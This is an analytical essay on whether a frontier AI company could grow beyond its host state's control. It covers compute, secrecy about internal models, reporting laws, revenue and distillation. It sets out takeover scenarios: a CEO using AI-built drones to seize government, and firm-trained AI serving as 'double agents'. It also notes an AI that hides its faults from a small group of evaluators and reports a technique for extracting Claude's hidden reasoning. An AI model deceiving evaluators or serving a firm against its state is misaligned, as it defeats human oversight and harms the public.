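# Whether an AI firm could meet all the conditions for surpassing its state at once

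## What surpassing a state would mean and what a firm would need

Frontier AI firms are the handful of companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that train AI models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. A firm's host state is the state whose law and force it mainly answers to, in most cases the United States. Several writers on the risks of AI have argued that one of these firms could grow so strong that its host state could no longer control it. The firm would need to be far ahead of its rivals, impossible for anyone to stop, able to pay for everything, and equipped with machines that can do physical work, all at the same time. Each of these conditions may be possible on its own, but one firm may not be able to meet them all together, because meeting one may undermine another.

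*Compute* means the specialised chips that firms use to train and run AI models, along with the data centres and power that support them. Few companies own much of it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control roughly 63% of global cloud capacity, according to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026) that argues for decentralised compute.

*Internal deployment* is a firm's use of a model for its own work, whether or not outsiders can also use it. Firms already use new models internally for months before releasing them, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. The best model in the world may therefore be unreleased.

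A *software intelligence explosion* is rapid, self-reinforcing progress in which AI systems improve AI software without needing more chips. *Extreme power concentration*, an article by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, explains that the first project to automate AI research might enter such a loop and pull away from everyone else, but that the loop may also never start, or may fizzle and let others catch up. AI companies already use AI to improve their own software. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in August that Anthropic produces 80% of its code with its own coding tool, and that OpenAI had used its model Sol to cut the cost of serving its models by 20%, which lets the same budget serve a quarter more. An explosion would require gains like this to continue, each one speeding up the next.

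### The definition, and what falls outside it

A firm surpasses its host state when the state can no longer compel it to do what it refuses to do. States compel companies through fines, court orders, licences, seizure of property and the arrest of executives, all backed by force. A firm would meet this definition if it could ignore an order and still have its buildings, chips and staff a month later. Paying the fine or getting the order withdrawn through lobbying would not be enough.

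Wealth alone is not enough for a firm to surpass its state. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, reports that Washington pulled Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, describes the step as a temporary restriction on foreign access. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. 80,000 Hours notes that no company earns as much as 1% of world output, while the largest national economy earns about a quarter.

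Influence over a state is harder to distinguish from surpassing it. 80,000 Hours also describes a future in which AI companies supply most of a government's revenue and the government mainly caters to them. Officials might never issue an order that the companies disliked, but as long as they could issue and enforce one, the companies would be very influential without having surpassed the state.

A state may no longer be able to enforce its orders on a firm for two reasons. The firm may be able to resist force, or the state may depend so heavily on what the firm supplies that enforcing an order would hurt the state more than giving way. Dependence comes in degrees, and a determined government may accept the harm and enforce the order anyway. A claim that a firm has surpassed its state through dependence is therefore weaker, and harder to check, than a claim that it could resist force.

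A successful coup changes who holds the state's power to compel but leaves that power intact. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* examines how a head of state, a group of officers or the head of an AI project could take over a government by replacing soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey one person, openly or in secret. A firm that surpasses its state, by contrast, leaves the government in office but no longer has to obey it.

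Surpassing a state can lead to a coup. In one of Forethought's illustrative scenarios, a company automates AI research, then replaces all its employees, raises trillions of dollars and builds a huge base of factories and general-purpose robots. The government tries to break it up as a monopoly. The chief executive orders the robots to manufacture an army of tiny drones, uses them against key military and government officials, and declares himself acting head of state. By the definition above, the firm had surpassed the state before the drone attack, once the government could no longer enforce a break-up.

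The third neighbouring idea, a "decisive strategic advantage", is broader. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2014 as a superiority in technology and other things sufficient to achieve "complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025). A firm with that advantage would also have surpassed its host state, since the host state is part of the world. But a firm could surpass the US government without gaining that advantage, because it could still face opposition from every other government.

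The EA Forum's glossary entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that whether an agent has such an advantage depends on its situation. A technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might be useless for that purpose today. Similarly, a firm might be too strong for a small host state but an easy target for the United States, and surpassing a host state becomes harder as that state acquires advanced AI of its own.

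### How a firm might get there

The fullest statement of the economic route is an appendix of only a few paragraphs, which Tom Davidson added to his Forethought essay on countries in August 2025. The appendix is on whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson calls the essay speculative and holds its conclusions tentatively.

The appendix rests on an argument about growth. If every economy grows exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes never change. Davidson argues that this would stop being true once AI can do both mental and physical work. Output could then buy more labour, which would produce more output, and the growth rate itself would climb. He illustrates the idea with the equation

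Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. Under this equation the growth rate at any moment equals k times current output, so bigger economies grow faster. Suppose k is 0.01 and two economies start at sizes 8 and 1. After ten periods they stand at 40 and about 1.1, and a gap of eight to one has become thirty-six to one.

Trade complicates this, because countries that trade with one another grow more like a single economy. A leader with a quarter of world output would face a bloc with the other three quarters, and the bloc would outgrow it, so the leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow the bloc. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth much.

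A company would have to reach that half in two steps, starting with a monopoly on frontier AI. It would automate AI research before its rivals, and a burst of better algorithms would give it a temporary lead. It might then entrench that lead by buying the vast majority of AI compute, which it could afford because its superior demonstrations attract investment or because its algorithms get more out of each chip. Davidson also lists lobbying for favourable regulation and sabotaging rivals, for example by cyber attack. Meanwhile, the firm would fight antitrust cases in court and try to make the government over-reliant on its services. If all this worked, the firm would control close to 100% of the world's cognitive labour, weighted by quality, for months or perhaps years.

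Because thinking alone cannot build things, the second step is to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories, machines and robots. Davidson puts the world's productive stock at about $400 trillion, so a firm spending $1 trillion a year would need two centuries to buy half of today's stock. It would instead have to build machines that build more machines, fast enough to overtake everyone else before a rival automates AI research and ends the monopoly. On his illustrative figures, its stock of machines would have to double about once a month. He concludes that a company could plausibly outgrow the world but probably would not, since it would need the monopoly and the self-replicating machinery "all without government intervention".

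Davidson also thinks the government would have very strong national security reasons to intervene, because industrial capacity on this scale converts into military power. The firm therefore needs the state to hold back while the state can still stop it. The appendix does not say when the state would lose that ability. This would presumably happen well before the firm owned half the world's capital, since resisting one government takes less than outproducing all of them.

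The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra sets this lower bar in a 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars, Cotra argues, governments will need AI to patch the software flaws that AI finds, audit AI-run fraud and guard against AI-run drones. This dependence is tolerable for now because the top firms are within a few months of one another and their products are fairly interchangeable. If AI begins to speed up AI research enormously, a lead of a few months could mean a far larger gap in capability. Ordinary institutions and other firms' AI might then be unable to defend against the leader's systems.

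From that point Cotra sees two routes. In the first, the firm sells its AI to the government, and law enforcement and the military come to depend on it wholly. If the firm has trained that AI to follow its own values or the chief executive's orders, the government is in effect staffed by double agents. In the second, the firm does not sell its most advanced AI to anyone, including the government. With sole use of a vast superhuman workforce, it could plausibly develop weapons fast enough to threaten the US military. Because of this risk, Cotra proposes requiring firms to offer for sale any model they use internally.

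On the first route, the state has the firm's best AI everywhere but cannot trust it, while on the second it doesn't have that AI at all. Both routes depend on how fast AI progress becomes, as Cotra stresses. If progress accelerated slowly, rivals would stay close enough to the firm to serve as alternative suppliers.

80,000 Hours discusses similar ideas under other names. It treats "outgrowing the world" as an economic force and classes the direct use of a huge AI workforce against a country as "overwhelming cognitive advantage". It says that in the economic case, today's institutions might continue to exist without clearly being able to enact important decisions the company disliked, which is very nearly the definition of surpassing the state.

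### A disputed quotation

In August 2026 the idea became the subject of a public quarrel over a remark attributed to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Gavin Baker, who runs investments at the hedge fund Atreides Management, told the *All-In* podcast that "multiple people I trust" had told him Amodei said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point", in the wording printed in Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?*. Baker did not claim to have heard the remark himself, and nobody has shown that it is genuine.

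Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, called the remark "completely false", Benzinga reported, and Sasha de Marigny, the company's head of communications, called it "Complete and utter nonsense", according to Kahn. According to a Chinese translation of the exchange by 瓦砾村夫 (2026), *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应*, Douglas also wrote that concentrated economic power is among the things Anthropic worries about most, that governments should not let any company have so much influence, and that the AI market is the most competitive in the world. Baker thanked Douglas for the correction and added that serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of the remark and believed it.

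Amodei replied at length on X, mostly about regulation. David Sacks, a co-host of the podcast and formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, pointed out that Amodei had not directly addressed the quotation. Amodei holds that AI is "*structurally* a technology that tends to concentrate power", chiefly because of scaling laws, the consistent patterns by which models improve as developers use more compute and data. He wants rules that "institutionally constrain the power of the frontier AI companies". Kahn reports that he said a tendency towards concentration is very different from a future with only one or a few companies.

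The evidence for the quotation is thin, because the sources are unnamed and the people who deny it have every reason to do so. Even if the remark was genuine, it was not a claim to surpass the state, because in Baker's account governments still exist alongside Anthropic. Baker also doubted the prediction. In the same exchange, as 瓦砾村夫 translates it, he wrote that the main risk he had seen for Anthropic some months earlier was nationalisation, brought on by Amodei's own words and conduct. Nationalisation would be a risk only if the state could still compel the firm.

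Amodei's public statements before and after the quarrel are consistent with Douglas's denial. Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, reported in February that he was uneasy about how power in the industry had concentrated almost overnight and by accident. In September Amodei said that "the government and the public needs to have a stake", in a clip that the journalist Aaron Rupar (2026) posted. Bolt (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*, describes him as preferring joint governance to control by the government alone. Statements of intent are little evidence of what a firm could do, and the conditions below would be the same whether a firm wanted to surpass its state or drifted into it.

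### The conditions, and who assumes them

Put together, these accounts yield six conditions:

- **A lasting lead in AI.** The firm's models stay well ahead of every rival's for long enough to use the advantage.
- **No effective interference.** The host state, rivals and other states either do not try to stop the firm or try and fail.
- **Money.** Revenue or investment covers the research, the chips and the building.
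- **Compute.** The firm has enough of it to train its models and to run them as a workforce.
- **Physical labour and production.** Robots, factories and supplies turn the AI's plans into objects.
- **Enough time.** The firm finishes before its lead runs out or its opponents organise.

No author assumes all six. The table compares Davidson and Cotra with the company scenario from *AI-Enabled Coups*.

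| Condition | Davidson | Cotra | *AI-Enabled Coups* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in AI | Monopoly for months or years | A few months' lead, which fast progress widens | Accelerating progress inside one company |
| No effective interference | Assumed outright | Not discussed | The government acts, too late |
| Money | About $1 trillion of capital to start from | Not discussed | Trillions in revenue and investment |
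| Compute | Buying most of it is one option among several | Not discussed | Not part of the scenario |
| Physical production | More than half the world's capital | Only implied, by the weapons on the second route | Factories and general-purpose robots |
| Time | A race against the end of the monopoly | Very fast AI progress | Years of invention within months |

Davidson comes closest to requiring every condition on the list. He leaves the compute condition partly open, because his firm could protect its lead by lobbying or sabotage instead, but it is hard to picture a monopoly on the world's cognitive labour without a great many chips. Cotra requires the fewest conditions, in part because some are left unstated. The second route, for example, depends on weapons, and whoever makes them needs a place to work and suppliers of materials.

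Money is the easiest condition to compare with a real firm. Kahn cites a report that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, more than seven times its pace at the end of 2025. A year of revenue at that rate is about a fifteenth of the $1 trillion of physical capital that Davidson's firm has at the start of its second step, and Anthropic must first use that revenue to pay for staff and compute.

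The writers agree more about time than about other points. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, a 2026 forum post, argues that speed is decisive because a firm escapes control only if it gains power faster than its opponents can combine against it.

The list leaves out secrecy because it is only one way to avoid interference, and a firm might manage without it. Davidson's firm lobbies and litigates openly. On Cotra's second route, the firm withholds its best AI from sale, which doesn't require hiding that the AI exists.

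### Three kinds of conflict

Two conditions may conflict because they cannot both be met. For example, a firm cannot sell a model to the public and also be its only user. A scenario that requires both, for the same model at the same time, fails however rich or clever the firm is. These strict conflicts are the most damaging to a scenario and probably the rarest, because a small change in what the scenario requires will often remove them.

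More often, meeting one condition makes another more expensive to meet. A firm could in principle buy most of the world's AI chips while the government leaves it alone, but purchases on that scale attract officials' attention, and money spent on placating them can't be spent on chips. Whether the firm could meet both conditions therefore depends on its budget and the total cost. A critic needs to show that the firm couldn't pay, not just that the cost exists, and a defender needs to give some explanation of where the money would come from.

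Other conditions can each hold, but only at different times. A firm might sell its models for several years, spend the revenue on data centres, and then stop selling and keep its next model to itself. Whether it could still surpass its state this way depends on which of its earlier advantages last. Data centres last for years, but customers' goodwill may end when the firm cuts them off, and its lead over rivals may shrink while it is still building.

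Each condition thus holds only for a limited time, its window, and the windows have to overlap or follow one another closely enough for the gains to carry over. In Davidson's second step, for example, the firm has its monopoly early but might not have its factories until later. If machines take longer to multiply than rivals take to catch up, the firm will lose its monopoly before it has the factories.

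## Secrecy: what would have to be hidden, from whom and for how long

A state can only stop what it knows about, so a firm that could not yet resist force might hide its progress until it could. The firm may hide a model's existence or capabilities, how fast its models are improving, or what it is using them for. It may hide any of these from the public, rivals or the state, but secrecy from the state matters most here because only the state can issue the orders that the firm wants to escape.

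Outsiders often know one of these facts without the others. Rumours about Q*, the OpenAI project behind the reasoning model o1, were circulating by November 2023, but OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months, according to *How useful is the information you get*, a 2026 post by Buck and Anders from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. In 2025 another OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) reports that the company did not plan to release it for months, so outsiders knew its best result but could not test it on anything else. Google has a coding assistant that only its own staff can use. Outsiders know what it is for, but few can say how good it is.

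One group can also learn a secret that another does not. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models. In July 2025 a staff member of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Delaney and Acharya, who list both cases, thought policymakers were "flying blind" about what firms had in-house. In 2026 the US government was better placed than the public with at least one model. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to organisations like the US government before opening a version to everyone, according to the South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026).

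### The case for a secret intelligence explosion

A firm undergoing a software intelligence explosion would have several reasons to keep it secret. It would mainly use its best models to speed up its own research, so it would care less about winning customers with them. Rivals that learned of the explosion might redouble their efforts, and a foreign state that stole the model could close the gap quickly. The firm might also fear that its own government would slow it down, shut it down or nationalise it.

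The host state may want a firm's AI project kept secret for military reasons. The project would then be hidden from the public and from other countries, but the state would be part of it, so the secrecy would not help the firm surpass the state.

People who worry about a secret explosion consider it plausible but somewhat unlikely, and they accept that there are good objections to it. To train its models, the firm might have to learn from large numbers of customers, who would then have access to an up-to-date model. Foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out. A project that needed a huge workforce would leak, and its data centres and power supply would be hard to hide. Investors also give money more readily to a firm that shows its results.

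The most distinctive reply to these objections is that if AI systems did most of the research, far fewer people would need to know about it. AI systems do not change jobs or chat with friends at other firms. The explosion might also last only a few months, and an employee who spoke up during that time might struggle to convince anyone, since the public has already heard so many inflated claims about AI.

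This reply deals with gossip and disloyalty, but secrets also leak by mistake. Fortune (2026) reported on 26 March that Anthropic had left a draft blog post about its Mythos model in an unsecured, searchable data store. The company then confirmed that the model existed and that some customers were already trying it. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the store held close to 3,000 files, and that days later Anthropic accidentally released the source code of its coding tool, Claude Code. An AI workforce might make fewer such mistakes than people do, or more, and there is little evidence either way.

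The reply also assumes more automation than firms had in mid-2026. In its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic judged its strongest model to be still well below its human engineers at AI research. As long as that is true, a firm needs many human researchers, and they will know roughly what it has. Officials would also find it easier to watch the right firms if only one or two could start an intelligence explosion.

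### What insiders know, and when others learn it

Buck and Anders's median guess is that, for someone trying to make AI go well, the inside information from working at a frontier AI firm is about as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. That is relative to a well-connected researcher who hears the industry's gossip, so an official without those contacts would be further behind.

Secrets in this field spread partly because staff at one firm follow rumours about others. Competition also pushes firms to release models sooner. OpenAI finished the first and largest stage of GPT-4's training about seven months before its release, and Buck and Anders doubt it could wait that long now. Some information does stay secret, sometimes without anyone realising it. Buck and Anders have heard that when OpenAI began using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to improve its models'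 written reasoning, it wrongly assumed other companies already knew about the technique.

The figure of 2.5 months applies to a period in which no firm is far ahead. Buck and Anders expect the gap to shrink further in the short term, then possibly to widen a great deal if one firm's AI starts to speed up its research. A firm that was sure of its lead would feel less pressure to release anything, and the gossip might stop, so the scenario's lead condition would make secrecy easier. If progress also became ten times as fast, a delay of 2.5 months would hide about two years of progress at the old rate.

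Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, guesses that a capability usually exists for three to nine months before it is publicly announced. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he predicts a longer gap for AGI, by which he means AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. His one exception is that secrecy might fail if the training itself required millions of customer interactions.

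Kokotajlo mainly argues that such a project would be dangerous. Only a few dozen people would check whether the new systems were trustworthy, and only the firm's leaders and a few officials would read their reports. An AI that tried to hide its faults would need to fool this small group only once. Even if the AI were trustworthy, the same group would have unprecedented power and could use it to take over the US government.

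He used to believe that openness would set off a dangerous race. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out through spying even if the American public does not. He proposes that firms publish the scores of their best internal models, give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use, and publish their reasons for thinking they are not endangering anyone. He concedes that this would let some bad actors learn some things sooner.

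Kokotajlo expects the firm to tell the White House about the project even if the firm's leaders have the worst intentions, because a president who was told early might protect it, while one who learned of it from someone else might shut it down. This complicates the idea that a firm could surpass its state by hiding from it, since the firm's most useful ally in keeping the secret would be part of that state. The firm would still have to mislead the president about the model's capabilities or purpose. Kokotajlo thinks a president would lack the expertise to evaluate the firm's safety claims and would hesitate to consult many outside experts because any of them might leak.

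One commenter on the essay argued that openness would not spread power widely either, because the US government would probably notice and take control if the developers went public and tried to set up a democratic process for deciding the AI's goals. Government control would go against Kokotajlo's hopes, but it would also mean that the state could still compel the firm.

### Models that firms held back in 2026

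The best-documented recent case is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, after the company spent 24 hours reviewing whether the model might damage its own systems, its first such review. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, so Anthropic gave it to a small number of partners for cyber defence. Anthropic explained this decision on 7 April in a system card, a long document on a model's abilities and risks. The partners belonged to a programme called Project Glasswing, to which Anthropic committed $100 million of free use.

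According to the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, Mythos Preview was the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 that its maker at first withheld from the public altogether. The public got nothing comparable until 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes as a "Mythos-class" model made safe for general use. That was fifteen weeks after the staff first had Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's existence had stayed secret for about a month, until the leak, and its detailed test results for six weeks.

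Anthropic disclosed a lot in April, including embarrassing examples of the model's mistakes and a survey in which one of 18 participants thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher. It also reported how fast its models were improving, using a single score that combined the results of many tests. The score had recently risen between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where Anthropic divided the earlier period from the recent one.

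An intelligence explosion would begin with AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic concluded that this was not happening, or at least not enough to double the pace of progress. Staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive, but research also needs compute, so the company estimated a smaller overall gain. When it investigated early claims that the model had made major research contributions on its own, the contributions turned out to be smaller than claimed. The most direct evidence was that the people behind the advances said they had made them without significant help from AI. This was also the evidence Anthropic could least support in public, because it considered the details "research-sensitive". Some external reviewers received more detail. Everyone else knew that the model existed, what it could do and how fast it was improving, but had to trust Anthropic about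 the cause of the improvement.

Firms can also hold back part of a model they have released. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners, with some safeguards removed. When a Fable 5 user asks about certain topics, a weaker model answers instead. According to Anthropic, those topics include building frontier AI models and attempts at distillation, which means training another model on Fable's outputs. Access still worked this way in late November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists Mythos 5.2 as available only to vetted organisations and Fable 5.2 as the public version.

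The state has sometimes wanted tighter limits than the firm. From 12 to 30 June, Washington restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, even for the company's foreign employees. DW reported that OpenAI also received a request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

There is no evidence in any of these cases that a firm was hiding a model from its government. The government had access to Mythos while the public was still waiting for it. But these cases are weak evidence about secrecy in general, because a model that a firm had successfully hidden would not be among the known cases.

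### What firms must report about internal models

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers of these models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these firms must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of the models. They must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

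The public learns much less. A large developer must publish a general framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. It must publish a report on a specific model only when it makes the model available to third parties, and access given mainly for testing does not count. An earlier version of the bill also required developers to publish risk assessments of internally used models, but lawmakers removed that requirement, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

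The law's definition of catastrophic risk is also too narrow to include a firm growing strong enough to ignore the government. It covers only the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model helps to create a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. The law also does not directly require a firm to report how capable its best internal model is, or that its research has become three times as fast.

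New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law but a little stricter. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same compute threshold and also requires confidential summaries about internal use. However, an office in the state's financial services department must agree to any alternative schedule for the summaries. Firms must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

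The two laws differ in who else in government can see the summaries about internal use. New York's office may pass them to other government bodies. California's law provides for sending incident reports and employees' reports to the federal government, but does not mention the summaries. The federal government, which has most of the power to stop a firm, may therefore never see California's summaries. Both states rely largely on the firm's own assessments, and neither law covers a model that reaches the frontier with less training compute than the threshold.

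The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they trained on, but the public could learn little from it about a model's abilities. Under the EU's code of practice for complying with the Act, firms should send regulators a report on a powerful model's risks before placing it on the market. A model that a firm uses only for its own work, and never sells in any form, falls largely outside these duties.

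### How much secrecy the scenario needs

A firm could surpass its state without keeping all of this hidden. On the second of Cotra's routes, where the firm keeps its most advanced AI to itself, officials might know that a new model exists and that the firm is using it for research. They might still do nothing because they think the model is only slightly better than those on sale. The firm would need them to keep believing this until it was strong enough to defy their orders.

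That could take a few months if AI research had become very fast. A few months is within Kokotajlo's estimate of the usual gap and not much longer than the interval between California's quarterly summaries. The process would take much longer if the firm also had to build factories, which are hard to hide. The firm could not count on alarmed officials to act slowly, since Washington restricted access to Fable 5 three days after its launch.

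Officials may also be unsure what a model can do even when nobody is hiding anything. Mythos Preview did so well on many of Anthropic's most objective tests that the company had to rely more on noisy trends and staff impressions. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion about automated research than it had been for any earlier model. Officials who read a short summary every three months would know less than the company, and could underestimate a model for a few months even if the firm honestly reported what it believed.

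## Secrecy against revenue

A firm that hides its best model still has to pay for the chips the model runs on. The usual way to raise that money is to sell access to the model, which means showing it to customers. This suggests an argument that no firm could stay hidden and stay ahead:

1. A firm must earn money to keep its lead.
2. The money comes from selling its best models.
3. Selling a model shows what it can do and lets rivals copy it.
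4. So the firm cannot both earn and hide.

The conclusion follows only if all three premises hold without exception. Each has exceptions, and the exceptions to the second weaken the argument most.

### Does the firm have to earn?

Anthropic rents computing capacity from several suppliers, including SpaceX. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports, from Anthropic's share prospectus, that the SpaceX bill would reach about $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year, once all the capacity was running, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. In May, SpaceX had put the figure at $1.25 billion a month, in a filing that Willison (2026) quoted. A software intelligence explosion would need no extra chips, but the firm would still have to pay for the ones it already uses.

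Investors could fund the firm for a while. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, a forum essay, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reached valuations of about $900 billion while spending more cash than they took in. Its author guesses that each could raise perhaps $250 billion to $500 billion more on those terms, but very probably not $1 trillion.

Whether the first premise holds therefore depends on how long the firm needs. Six months of the SpaceX capacity costs less than $19 billion, which a well-funded firm might already have in the bank. Five years at the same price costs about $186 billion for that supplier alone. A firm that expected to finish within months could stop earning revenue and live on its savings, but one that also had to build factories probably couldn't.

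### Earning without selling the best model

The simplest alternative is to sell a weaker model at a high price. If a firm is far enough ahead, its second-best model still beats anything its rivals offer, and it can keep the best one for its own research.

The size of a firm's lead limits how much it can keep secret while still charging more than its rivals, because customers pay extra only for the part of the lead that they can buy. A firm that is nine months ahead could sell a model three months better than its rivals' best and keep the other six months of progress to itself. A firm that is only three months ahead has little to hold back, and if it sells a model no better than its rivals', it will struggle to charge more than they do.

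Several evenly matched firms could in theory all decide not to sell access to their models, because competition would drive prices down to the cost of running them. But the first firm to sell would have every customer to itself for a while, so the arrangement would be hard to sustain.

A firm can also sell products that it builds with a hidden model. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz made the case for this in July 2026, in Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*. Frontier firms now sell much of their AI through an API, a connection that lets other companies' software send requests to a model and pay by the amount of text. Kantrowitz argues that the best strategy depends on how crowded the frontier is:

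- If one or two firms have a long lead, they should sell their models at a high markup.
- If several firms are roughly tied, models will fetch little and the money will be in products.
- If a firm has a narrow lead, as he thinks OpenAI and Anthropic do, it may do best to keep its newest model and use it to build products that competitors can't match.

He expects five to seven firms at the top, and cites Claude Code and ChatGPT's built-in coding tools as signs that the leaders are already moving towards products. He acknowledges that withholding the best models would probably destroy the firms' API revenue just as they prepare to sell shares to the public.

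On this account, a firm with a long lead has the best reason to sell. The scenarios for surpassing a state assume instead that such a firm keeps its best model to itself. But Kantrowitz is asking what would make the most money, and a firm that wanted power might accept a lower profit. Its shareholders might object, and would at least want an explanation.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rejected hoarding in an interview that week. Kantrowitz quotes him as saying "I want to put that in everyone's hands" and "Concentration of power with AI is a terrifying thing." These statements would embarrass OpenAI if it later changed course, but they don't bind the company.

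The third alternative is for the firm to use its model to make money directly, for example in financial trading or drug discovery. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* makes the fullest case for this. It argues that the total value of a trading edge is inversely proportional to the number of firms that share it. Taken literally, this means that if one firm alone would make V, n firms would make V/n together and V/n² each. Two firms would each earn a quarter of what one would earn alone, and three would each earn a ninth. A firm that trades for itself also avoids splitting the gains with a customer.

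The essay offers no data for that exact formula, but its direction is plausible for trading, where firms compete for the same mispriced shares. It is much less plausible for most of what customers do with AI. A hospital that uses a model to write its letters loses nothing when another hospital does the same, so selling to both earns more than selling to one. Keeping a model private is most profitable in markets that resemble a contest, which are only part of the economy.

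Drug discovery is also slow to bring in revenue, because a new drug needs years of human trials before it can go on sale, and regulators examine the results. A firm could sell a promising compound to a drug company earlier, but for less money, and the buyer would want to know why it should expect the compound to work.

AI firms show some signs of interest in both fields. The essay's author says that AI firms already work with trading firms, and that Anthropic has bought Coefficient Bio, which could plausibly help it discover drugs. The author also mentions rumours that Safe Superintelligence, the start-up led by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, trades with its own AI. The essay gives no source or figures for these rumours, so the rumours are not evidence that an AI firm can support itself by trading.

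### What rivals gain from a model on sale

A firm that sells access to a model reveals what the model can do, because any buyer, including a government official, can test it. It is less clear whether selling access also lets rivals copy the model.

The best-known method is distillation. A follower sends the leader's model many tasks, saves the responses and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The most useful responses include the model's reasoning, which it writes out before answering. Leading firms try to hide this, and Claude returns a coded reference in place of its raw reasoning. But Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese firm Moonshot found it could save a reference, open a new session and get Claude to turn the reference back into text.

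In 2025 the Chinese firm DeepSeek released several small models trained on outputs from its reasoning model R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores on AIME and MATH, which contain competition mathematics problems, and GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the table gives the number active at any one time.

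| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the original) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Largest copy | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Second-smallest copy | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Smallest copy | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest copy came close to R1 on all three tests. The smallest did well on MATH but not on GPQA, where random guessing would score about 25%. A follower can therefore copy a narrow skill into a small model, but copying the whole range takes a large model and the compute to run it.

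*The Distillation Game* (2026) reports a similar pattern with commercial models as teachers. The researchers trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, on worked answers from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The small model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from under 1% to 52–55%. Training on questions and final answers alone raised it only to about 3%, so nearly all of the gain came from the working. On the harder MATH problems, the model scored about 11% after training on final answers alone, and only 12–16% after training on the commercial models' working.

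Followers distil on a far larger scale in practice than in research experiments. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic had detected campaigns by seven Chinese labs, and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. These counts are all Anthropic's own. In the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026) quoted an expert who called an earlier accusation against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and pointed out that distillation is common throughout the industry.

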